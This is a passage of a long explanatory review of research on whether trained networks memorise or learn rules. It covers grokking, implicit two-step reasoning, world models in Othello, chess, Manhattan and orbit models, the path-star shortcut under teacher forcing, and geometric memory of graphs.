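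Varma and colleagues explain which circuit a network ends up using, but not how the network's size affects which one it learns first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, first trained small transformers on random answers to measure how much they can memorise, and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. Half of the division table modulo 113 has 6,328 entries. Storing that many arbitrary answers takes about 43,000 bits, so a network would need roughly 55,000 weights to memorise them.

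Some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise their training set generalised without delay. Speed predicted whether a network would memorise first better than capacity did. Song and Ye counted the epochs a network took to fit random answers containing as much information as the training set, and the epochs it took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions. Small networks learned to divide faster than they could have memorised. As networks grew, memorisation sped up more than learning to divide did, and past a certain size it came first.

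Ranking the ten primes from 97 to 139 by the network size at which the two times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988). The sizes themselves matched less closely, as grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing point. Formulas fitted to the two times predicted that for primes above about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorise first, because the tables become too large. Song and Ye found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

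These results are about whether networks memorise answers or learn the rule first, and the delay between the two could be tiny. Song and Ye count any delay as grokking. In arithmetic modulo 113, networks with about 138,000 weights memorised first in all ten runs, but the shortest delay was two epochs, far less than the thousandfold delay that Power and colleagues saw. Another reasonable way of scoring training accuracy also makes the memorisation times two to fourteen times shorter.

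For a fixed set of examples, a bigger network was more likely to memorise first, which complicates the idea that bigger models are more likely to learn rules. A larger set of examples made memorising first less likely. For a language model, the effect of size therefore depends on how much text it trains on relative to how much it can store, which a later section covers.

### Questions that take two steps

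Modular addition is a single operation, but reasoning usually combines several pieces of information. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to combine two facts without writing out intermediate steps. In the composition task, the network needs the first fact to find the second. To say where a book's author was born, for example, it has to identify the author and then find the birthplace. In the comparison task, it looks up two facts of the same kind, such as two people's ages, and decides which is greater. The transformers learned both tasks, but only by grokking, with training continued long after they had fitted the training answers.

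The networks still succeeded at comparison but failed at composition when tested on facts they had learned individually but never combined with others during training. They had not learned a fully general rule for finding one fact and using it to look up the next.

The likely reason is the order of the layers. The network must identify the author before it can look up the birthplace, so the second lookup has to happen in a later layer. But standard transformers typically retrieve single facts in early layers, as *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) explains, and each layer has its own weights, so later layers may be unable to retrieve a birthplace that early layers can. If the training questions often use that birthplace as a second step, training can store it again in a later layer. If they never do, storing a second copy wouldn't reduce the training loss. Comparison avoids the problem because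 the network can look up both ages at the same time in its early layers.

Wang and colleagues suggested letting layers share knowledge, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* follows this up with transformers that reuse the same weights in several layers. After long training, such models can answer unseen combinations, but even their general circuit transferred less well to new facts than the researchers had expected. On familiar kinds of question, the network followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking. The paper describes grokking as fitting memorised facts into a reasoning structure that had already formed.

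This finding is awkward for both sides. The composition circuit computes an intermediate result, which a blurry copy of the training text would not require. But training made the circuit only as general as the training questions required. A test on new combinations of familiar facts would have suggested that the network had learned the whole rule.

### Memorised errors that depend on the rule

In grokking, a model first memorises answers and then replaces them with the rule. *Reason to Rote* found the opposite order in its addition models. The models were trained on 40,000 four-digit sums, of which 5% had wrong answers. For 3012 + 2473, for example, the data might give 7143 instead of 5485. After about 4,000 steps, the models predicted the right first digit for nearly all of these altered sums, although they had never seen the right answers. They began to memorise the wrong answers only after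 step 5,000.

To measure how much of the correct addition remained, the researchers converted each layer's activations into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. The prediction from the next-to-last layer was the right first digit about half the time and the memorised wrong digit about 10% of the time. The prediction from the last layer was almost always the wrong digit. The first digit is a fairly easy test of addition, because it depends only on the first digits of the two numbers and whether there is a carry.

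A second task gives better evidence that memorisation uses the reasoning steps. Models learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" A model has to identify the mentor, Drew, to work out the answer, but it could repeat a memorised wrong answer by linking it directly to the question. The researchers edited the models' activations to remove the information that probes used to identify the mentor. This made the models much less likely to give the memorised wrong answers, though it harmed correct reasoning on unseen questions more.

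A model may therefore use part of the rule to recall a memorised answer. Karpathy's proposal to strip out memorised knowledge and keep the core then looks harder to carry out, because *Reason to Rote* warns that attempts to reduce memorisation could damage reasoning if the two share components. However, only a small fraction of the answers were wrong, and *Reason to Rote* acknowledges that the models would stop generalising with enough wrong answers.

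### True rules and false rules

The wrong answers in those experiments were arbitrary, but people often make mistakes in consistent ways. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this consistency matters. Each of his main training sets contained 5,000 mathematics problems, and each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one set the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem.

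Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the right solution with one wrong one. That can create a preference out of nothing. Suppose an error can take five forms. A model that simply reproduces the frequencies in the data gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.1, so the right one wins every comparison. Krestnikov instead compares it with all the possible wrong ones together:

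share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that reproduces the frequencies now scores exactly 50%.

With random errors, correct solutions had a share of 59.0% in the largest model, which had 86 million weights. The same model scored 87.4% on the usual pairwise test. Smaller models had shares below 50%, partly because they assigned probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the data. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. The wrong solutions were slightly shorter in that case, and the share was closer to 50% among solutions of equal length. Training therefore gave the largest model a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, but none over a consistent false rule.

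Krestnikov tried and failed to confirm that compression explains this, and he withdrew several claims from the first version of the paper. The explanation seems plausible because a false rule can be as short as a true one, while random errors have to be stored one by one. In one test, the false rule used a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If longer false rules were harder to learn, the share of correct solutions should have risen with the length of the table. In the 86-million-weight model it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The 55.6% is also puzzling, because the false rule with one constant was consistent and the model still favoured correct solutions.

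The correct share did depend on whether the model could learn to predict the error. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, it was about 55 to 57% with random errors, but only 43 to 45% when a single visible digit determined which error appeared. The lower figures don't prove that the models gave the false answers a higher probability than the right ones, because the right ones might just have become less probable. At 474 million weights, the correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one that the rule would produce.

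This fits one part of Sutskever's argument. If a false rule helped to produce the text, a good predictor has to learn it along with the true one, so learning the process behind the text doesn't mean learning what is true. It is weaker evidence on whether the models reason. When models with up to 86 million weights wrote out their own solutions, they never got a multi-step arithmetic problem right.

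### How far this is from pretraining

Nanda and colleagues trained their network 40,000 times on the same 3,800 or so pairs. Power and colleagues, in a million-step run, went through their training set about 100,000 times. In pretraining, a model is trained on most of its text about once, so memorising a passage helps only if that passage, or something very like it, comes up again. Grokking in its original form can't happen in a single pass, because there is no long period in which the network fits the training examples but fails on new ones.

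A single pass should therefore favour rules more than these experiments do, at least for text that rarely repeats. Krestnikov's larger models give some direct evidence, because they trained for less than half of one pass through their data and still showed the small preference for correct solutions over random errors. But a program generated all the problems from a few templates, so even new problems closely resembled those in the training set.

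The tasks are also much cleaner than text. In an addition table, one rule explains every entry, and the network has nothing else to learn. Web text contains subtraction scattered among recipes, sports results and typos, and a language model has to use the same weights to predict all of it. Nobody knows how many different subtractions a language model would need to see before a general borrowing procedure became more efficient than a collection of heuristics. Varma and colleagues expect their ideas about efficiency and speed to carry over to language models, but point out that efficiency is harder to define there because no single circuit can fit all the training data.

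## Models trained on game moves, street routes and orbits

Board games, street maps and orbits fall between an addition table and ordinary text. Their rules are exact, so researchers can check a model against them. But each move changes a hidden state, such as the position of the pieces, which the training data never shows. To predict well, a model may have to work out that state and update it with each move.

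### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

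Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the model received no information about the rules or which squares were neighbours. After it was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the researchers trained another model on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That model's error rate was 0.02%.

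They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer of its own, applied to the network's seventh layer, was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the untrained network. If the probe itself were computing the board, it should have done as well on the untrained network.

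Next, they edited the activations to change the probe's output for one square, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model missed or wrongly included an average of 0.12 moves per position. Its predictions before the edit averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model's representation of the board therefore passes all three tests for a reasoning-like representation, even though the model was trained only to predict the next move.

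The linear probes failed because they were trained to identify each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they found that it represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player and Black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and White is to move. Working out the colour therefore means combining two facts as in the XOR problem, which a linear probe can't do. Linear probes trained to identify whose disc was on each square could read the board, and a simple linear edit was enough to change the model's moves.

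A model can represent the board without using it to predict moves. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023), the board could be read from a model with only one layer, but only deeper models used it to predict moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. That is some evidence that training tends to produce such a representation when the data are as clean as Othello moves.

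### A board built from local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, complicated this picture by concluding that the model had learned a collection of local rules. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, describe the post as showing that the Othello model's world model is fragmented. One local rule might be that if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 holds an opposing disc and C4 one of the player's own, then the disc on B4 flips. Such a rule covers only one capture on one part of the board.

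This is evidence that OthelloGPT doesn't use a short general procedure, but much weaker evidence that it lacks a representation of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research found that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. On that account, the model does represent the board, and it uses the local rules to compute that representation.

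Local rules are also less of a limitation in Othello than in arithmetic, because an Othello board has only 64 squares, while numbers can be of any length. There are 960 ways to capture a line, counting each combination of playable square, direction and number of trapped discs, so 960 local rules would be enough to update the board perfectly. A network with 25 million weights has room for them. But these rules would fail on a 10 × 10 board, while a person who knows the general rule for capturing could look further along each line.

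### Chess models under attack

Low error rates on ordinary games can hide gaps of this kind, so Balogh and Jelasity looked for them in chess. They trained 24 transformers with 86 million weights each, using different data and training tasks. An attacker then played White against each model, always choosing the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one.

Balogh and Jelasity could force illegal moves from every model. One model, trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97.2% of games against this attacker. The figure was 67.3% when White moved at random, and 17.2% when White played the moves the model itself rated most likely. The standard is strict because one illegal move counts as failure for the whole game. A model with an independent 1% chance of making an illegal move on each turn would fail in about a third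 of games in which it made 40 moves. The attack shows that the model has not learned chess perfectly, but a model can have a good representation of the board and still fail this test.

The probe results are more damaging to the claim that chess models track the board, which earlier studies had based on probes and legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their models, the board state their probes recovered had no causal role in the next prediction. They also trained some models to both predict moves and report the board state. With the same 10 million random games as training data, the extra task made no useful difference against the strongest attacker, which still succeeded in 97.6% of games.

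### Two routes to the same corner

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board, because in some games almost any move is legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a version of Connect 4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, in which play continues until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. They use this example to argue for testing models beyond the next token.

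Researchers took pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions, such as north or south-west. One model trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. Almost every next turn the models predicted was legal. For pairs of places not seen in training, the shortest-route model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

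The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, so any continuation that is legal after one is also legal after the other. The researchers had the model generate 30 continuations after one route, then checked whether it gave every step a probability above 1% after the other route. A single failure gave the pair a score of zero. The distinction test compares routes that lead to different states, and checks whether the model can identify continuations that are legal after one but not after the other.

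They also tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one, and the model had to continue from there. They ran all these tests on Li and colleagues' Othello models too, including one trained on human championship games.

| Training data | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid sequences with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
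| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Manhattan, altered shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns reduced its valid routes from 99% to 69%. The model trained on random walks was much more robust, and still completed 74% of its routes when 75% of its turns were replaced.

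Random data therefore gave much better results than purposeful data in both the city and the game. Shortest routes pass through few unusual places, and expert Othello games reach few unusual positions. But the random datasets were also far larger, so the better results could be due to their variety, their size or both. The random walks contained 4.7 billion tokens, compared with 120 million for the shortest routes, and there were 20 million random Othello games, compared with about 112,000 championship games.

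Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model's map was incoherent. They generated 6,400 routes with the model and drew the streets those routes would require. The drawing included streets in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they instead took correct routes and added random errors at the model's error rate, the drawing was much closer to the real Manhattan.

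### The map behind the mistakes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a very different conclusion. Probes could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new data. They then edited the model's position so that it appeared to be next to its destination, and checked whether its next turn would lead there. It did in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

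They found that the model represented streets as well as intersections. When they inserted the representation of an intersection and then gave the model a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other in 76.6% of cases, and was among the five that grew most in 93.3%. The model also encoded the direction of the destination. When they removed this encoding, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant places.

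Interference between representations of different intersections could explain why the model makes mistakes despite having such a good map. The representations of more than 4,500 intersections overlap heavily, with 90% of their variation in only 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the representation of another can become active and make an illegal turn more likely. This happened most in situations that are rare in training, such as being at least 60 moves into a ride and still 20 or more moves from the destination. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90% in the four main kinds of failure.

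This also changes how to read the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the model failed the test on 94 of them. In every pair, they could read the correct intersection from the model after both routes, so it had not represented one place as two. It failed during the long continuations that followed. Moving the destination further away without changing the two routes lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167.

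The reply is convincing on the narrow question of whether this model contains a map. It doesn't make the model reliable, and it is mainly about the best of the three Manhattan models, so it can't rescue the two that trained on shortest routes. Some changes to the training task seem to help. Teoh and colleagues report a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi data when a model also learns to predict its own next activations, the highest of the four methods they compared. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) finds that predicting several tokens at once also improves compression. (Choosing a route is a planning problem too, and a later section covers planning on graphs.)

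### Predicting planets without the force

Johannes Kepler used the shapes of planets' orbits to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained those shapes and applied to problems Kepler's method couldn't handle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would more closely resemble Kepler's method or Newton's law.

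Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, which produced 20 billion tokens. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin was a token. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

To find out what it had learned, the researchers used what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the activations. It gives the model a little training on a new task and examines how the model generalises. The idea is easiest to see in their simplest case, a counter that moves left or right along a line of five positions:

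1. They gave each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They briefly trained a copy of the model on 100 sequences of moves, each labelled according to the final position.
3. They used that copy to predict labels for new sequences.
4. They repeated this with 100 different random labellings.

If the model bases its labels on positions, it should always give the same label to two sequences that end in the same position, and often give different labels to two that end in different positions. The probe measures consistency rather than accuracy because no single label is correct for a position that the training examples leave out.

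For planets, the labels were simple functions of the Newtonian state (relative positions, relative velocities and masses). The model did badly, often giving similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The researchers then trained it to predict the force on a planet, which follows

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, its other force predictions were poor. They then trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples they got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that had access to the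 true state recovered Newton's law every time.

These formulas describe bad predictions, and we shouldn't take them as laws the network had stored. The comparison is also a little unfair, because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the model couldn't work out the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by training the model on two force values from each test orbit, which determines the effect of the masses. They also got similar results with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose masses can be worked out from their motion.

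### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the training set-up largely caused the failure. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins with separate tokens, so a model had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the released model, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86. A model with a distorted representation of space will struggle to calculate distances, and therefore forces.

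Adding a little noise to the inputs during training stopped small errors from building up. With this change and continuous coordinates in place of tokens, the transformer predicted orbits better than the token-based version, but it still didn't consistently represent forces. What it represented depended on how many past positions it could use.

Two positions are enough for a Newtonian prediction, because for a short time step Δt

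r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. When the model could use only two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, and the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with about 0.9. With 100 positions it was the other way round. The probes recovered the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9.

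The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. So the Keplerian models had a lower loss here than the Newtonian ones. Liu and colleagues say that the Keplerian models are effectively memorising the training distribution, which seems harsh. An ellipse is a compact description that works for orbits the model has never seen, so it is much closer to a rule than to a lookup table. But it doesn't explain why the orbit has that shape, and it wouldn't carry over to a problem where the shape is different.

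The study weakens the claim that transformers can't represent the force law, but it doesn't overturn the 2025 result. Its models predicted continuous numbers, not tokens. Every orbit had the same central mass, so the models never had to infer the mass. The evidence comes from linear probes, and the researchers report no test of whether the models would reuse the force on a new task.

### Reusing the board on a new task

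These standards can give very different results for the same kind of model, as research on Othello shows. The board can be decoded from Li and colleagues' model and affects its moves. But Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to a transformer trained on Othello, and the transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for separating different ones, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843.

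One reason may be that this test gives every board an arbitrary label. The labels of two boards that differ by a single disc are as unrelated as those of any other pair, so a model that represents the board square by square will tend to confuse them. Pretraining did help on tasks where the squares matter, evidently because the model could reuse something it had learned. It raised accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on saying which colour had more discs, and from 85.5% to 96.5% on comparing the top and bottom halves of the board.

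The model may reuse less than the whole board. Vafa and colleagues found that models were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. When they trained a model to output the full board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Manhattan model, where intersections with the same exits have similar representations. This is harmless, and even useful, for predicting the next turn, because mistaking one such intersection for another still leads to a legal turn. But two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later, so according to the theory of belief states, an ideal predictor would need to distinguish them.

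These results distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that a model predicts accurately, that a state can be decoded from it, and that it can reuse that state. In the version of Connect 4 with tall columns, a model can predict accurately without tracking the state of the game. The one-layer Othello model shows that a state can be decodable even if the model doesn't use it. A reusable state has to support new tasks with little extra training, which is a higher standard than the three tests for a reasoning-like representation. Sutskever's argument requires only a state that helps to predict the text, while the hope that a model will discover new science from its data depends on a reusable one.

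### From closed worlds to ordinary text

Like addition tables, these worlds are much tidier than text. The random walks contained more than 200 tokens for each of Manhattan's roughly 21 million combinations of position and destination, and text doesn't cover the situations people write about nearly as thoroughly. Text also resembles the championship games and shortest routes more than the random games and routes, because people write for a purpose and rarely describe what would have happened if they had done something odd. The models trained on purposeful data were the ones that failed when the sequence took an unusual turn.

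Text has one large advantage, though, because it can include the rules. The Othello model had to infer captures from lists of moves, whereas a language model can be trained on an explanation of the game, and on thousands of explanations of gravity. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force test on three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, but didn't say that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor, although all three models had presumably been trained on many statements of Newton's law. But the test covered only five solar systems, and none of the models was a base model.

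## Tasks where next-token training rewards a shortcut

The models trained on Othello moves and street routes predicted the next token very well, though they struggled in unusual situations. On some other tasks, ordinary training fails to produce a good next-token predictor, even though the same network can learn the task after a small change to its training. These tasks are direct evidence against the fourth premise of Sutskever's argument, that gradient descent brings networks close to the ideal predictor.

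### Training with the answer in view

When a language model writes an answer, each token it produces becomes part of its input for the next one. During training, it instead receives the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. For example, a model that writes one digit at a time learns to predict the last digit of "226 − 68 = 158" from the input "226 − 68 = 15", even if it would have started its own answer with 16.

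Critics of next-token prediction often focus on text generation, where even a small chance of error at each token adds up over a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this criticism assumes the model has learned to predict each token well. Such a model may have a good plan and only slip while carrying it out, so software that checks its work and backtracks could correct its mistakes. They worry instead that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning the plan at all.

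Training may learn a shortcut and never find a better next-token predictor, even if one exists. The usual defence of next-token prediction shows only that a good enough predictor can represent any probability distribution over texts, because any such distribution can be written as a product of next-token probabilities.

### A star with two arms

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle called the path-star task. Picture a centre, node 50, with two arms. One runs 50, 12, 83, 4, 61 and the other runs 50, 37, 9, 70, 25. The prompt lists the links in random order, with the node nearer the centre first in each pair:

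9 70, 50 12, 83 4, 70 25, 50 37, 4 61, 12 83, 37 9

The prompt ends with the centre and a goal, here 25, and the model has to write the route 50, 37, 9, 70, 25.

An easy way to solve this is to work backwards from the goal. The link that ends in 25 comes from 70, so the next step is to find the link that ends in 70, and so on back to the centre. The model then only has to write the route in reverse.

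Teacher forcing makes an even easier method possible. To predict 70, the model receives 50, 37 and 9, so it only has to find the link that begins with 9. The same method predicts every node after 37 without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from his trainer. The method doesn't work for 37 itself, because two links begin with 50.

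A model that copies in this way and guesses the first step has a loss of log₂ d bits on the answer, where d is the number of arms. With ten arms that is 3.3 bits, the same loss as guessing the culprit's name in a detective novel with ten suspects. An ideal predictor would have no loss on the route. The puzzle is also a purer test than the novel, because once the model has learned to copy, only the first step is left to learn.

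Without copying, the later steps would have taught the model how to find the first one. If it had to work out 70 from the goal, then 9 from 70, it would learn the backward search one link at a time. Copying makes those tokens predictable without the search, so they stop providing a training signal for it, and the model has to discover the whole search from the first step alone. If each backward move could use any of ten operations, an arm of this length would allow 1,000 combinations of three moves, and a path of 20 nodes would allow 10¹⁸ combinations of 18. A combination with a single wrong move leads to an arbitrary node, so its loss gives almost no indication that the other moves were right.

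Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge a weak point in this argument. Every backward move here is the same operation, so a network biased towards repeating one operation would have far fewer combinations to try.

### Accuracy with and without the shortcut

They trained three kinds of network on 200,000 puzzles each: a small transformer, a recurrent network called Mamba, and GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI had already trained on web text. The test puzzles had the same shape as the training puzzles, with different node numbers and link orders. GPT-2 Large gave these results, in percent:

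| Graph (path length includes the centre) | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Trained on first step only | Answer hidden in training | Route written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
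| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After ordinary training, all three networks did about as well as guessing, or worse on the 20-arm graph. In most cases they had fitted the training puzzles perfectly, so a shortage of training doesn't explain the failure. The copying trick can't supply the first steps of those puzzles, so the networks had presumably memorised those steps. The researchers also trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 epochs in case the rule appeared late, as in grokking, but it did not.

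To check that the networks were copying, the researchers gave them a first step onto a randomly chosen arm. On every graph except the one with 20 arms, the networks then followed that arm to its end between 95.9% and 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

One way to remove the shortcut is to hide the answer by replacing its tokens in the input with identical placeholders, so the network has to work out every node from the list of links. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large solved most of the shorter puzzles. It learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as we would expect if it was working backwards from the goal. But hiding the answer made the task too hard in many cases. GPT-2 Large failed completely on two of the graphs in the table, Mamba failed on all of them, and the small transformer learned only the simplest.

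Writing the route backwards worked much better. Each node then follows from the one before by a simple lookup. All three networks came close to 100%, though the small transformer and Mamba still failed with 20 arms. The architecture could therefore carry out the search and could be trained to do so by gradient descent.

The networks in the column for the first step alone had no later tokens to copy, yet they still did no better than guessing. So copying removes the help that the other steps could have given, rather than damaging the network's ability to learn the first step.

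Three-digit addition gave a milder version of the same result. In 226 + 178 = 404, the first digit depends on a carry from columns whose digits the model writes later. A small transformer needed fewer examples when the answer was hidden, and slightly fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect a shortcut here too, because the leading digits give some information about the later ones, but they could not say exactly what it was.

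The path-star result refutes the claim that next-token training always finds a general procedure when one would lower the loss. It does not show how often training fails this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they note that a model might solve the puzzle if its earlier training had included worked examples of path-finding.

### Storing the star in the weights

Every prompt in that study contained a new graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) instead had the network memorise one giant star-shaped graph. In some training examples, the network received a node and had to output a neighbour. In others, it received the end of an arm and had to output the route from the centre. They left out the routes for some arms, so the network saw the links in those arms only one at a time.

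They then trained models on only the first step of each route, the task on which the earlier models had failed. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, transformers and Mamba found the first step for unseen arms with accuracy as high as 100%. A star of that size with arms ten nodes long would have about 5,000 arms, so a random guess would be right 0.02% of the time.

This is surprising if the network stores links as a lookup table. In the standard picture, which the researchers call associative memory, each node has an arbitrary list of numbers Φ, and a matrix W records which nodes are linked:

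score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The score is high only for direct neighbours. Getting from the end of an arm to its first node would take a series of lookups, and training on the first step alone should leave that series as hard to discover as before.

In what they call geometric memory, the network moves the nodes' own vectors so that their positions reflect the graph:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Suppose the model stored the two arms in the earlier example this way, with node 25 at (0.1, 0.9), node 37 at (0.2, 0.8) and node 12 at (0.9, 0.1). The score for 25 and 37 is 0.74, and for 25 and 12 it is 0.18. The model can choose the right arm by comparing these two scores, without going through nodes 70 and 9. In the trained networks, the last node of an arm was closer to the first node of its own arm than to the first nodes of other arms. When the researchers froze the vectors so that training couldn't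 rearrange them, the networks failed the task.

The links contain this information about distant nodes only indirectly. The graph can be written as a matrix A, with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The entries of A^ℓ then count the routes of ℓ steps between each pair. Raising A to a higher power also magnifies its strongest patterns, the top eigenvectors, relative to the rest. If one pattern has strength 2 and another has strength 1, their strengths in A^10 are 1,024 and 1. A network that mostly keeps the strongest patterns of A therefore keeps those that matter most over long distances. The researchers found that a very simple two-layer model does this, even when it has more than enough room to store every pattern.

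### Why the geometry is hard to explain

Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered the usual reasons for a network to learn structure rather than a table, and found evidence against each one:

- **The task might require it.** But the geometry also appeared in networks trained only on single links, with no routes to find.
- **The network might have no room for a table.** But on small graphs, the same networks could fit the links with a lookup table when their node vectors were frozen. The geometry also appeared without weight decay.
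- **A table might be harder for gradient descent to find.** But on a tiny star, a table formed in two training steps and the geometry took about 100.
- **The geometry might be a shorter description.** But for sparse graphs such as stars and rings, they calculate that a table takes at most twice as many bits, and in some versions no more.

The last point is a little less decisive than the others, because a twofold saving could still favour the geometry. But that saving is tiny compared with what addition saves over a large table of sums. The links of a star follow no rule for inferring a missing one, so the break-even calculation from compression theory gives little reason to expect structure. The researchers suggest that the preference for strong patterns also operates in deeper networks, but they leave open why it leads to the geometry rather than the table.

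This result doesn't fit a simple division between memorising and reasoning. By memorising individual links, the network acquired information about pairs of nodes that had never appeared together. An approximate copy of the training examples wouldn't contain this information, which helped the network answer new questions that seemed to need many steps. But the network seems to have avoided a chain of reasoning, since it can choose the right arm without identifying the nodes in between.

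It also matters whether the facts are in the model's weights or only in the prompt. If the same cities appear in thousands of training documents, a model could arrange them in its weights in this way, and might then answer a question about two cities that no document mentions together. This kind of memory helps less with a new detective novel, because the clues are only in the prompt, as the links were in the original path-star task.

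The evidence so far comes only from symbolic tasks. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe results on silent reasoning in natural language as mixed. They also found that the largest stars required training on each link in both directions, which ordinary text often doesn't provide. Geometric storage is also approximate, so it might lead a model to associate unrelated things.

### Predicting several tokens at once

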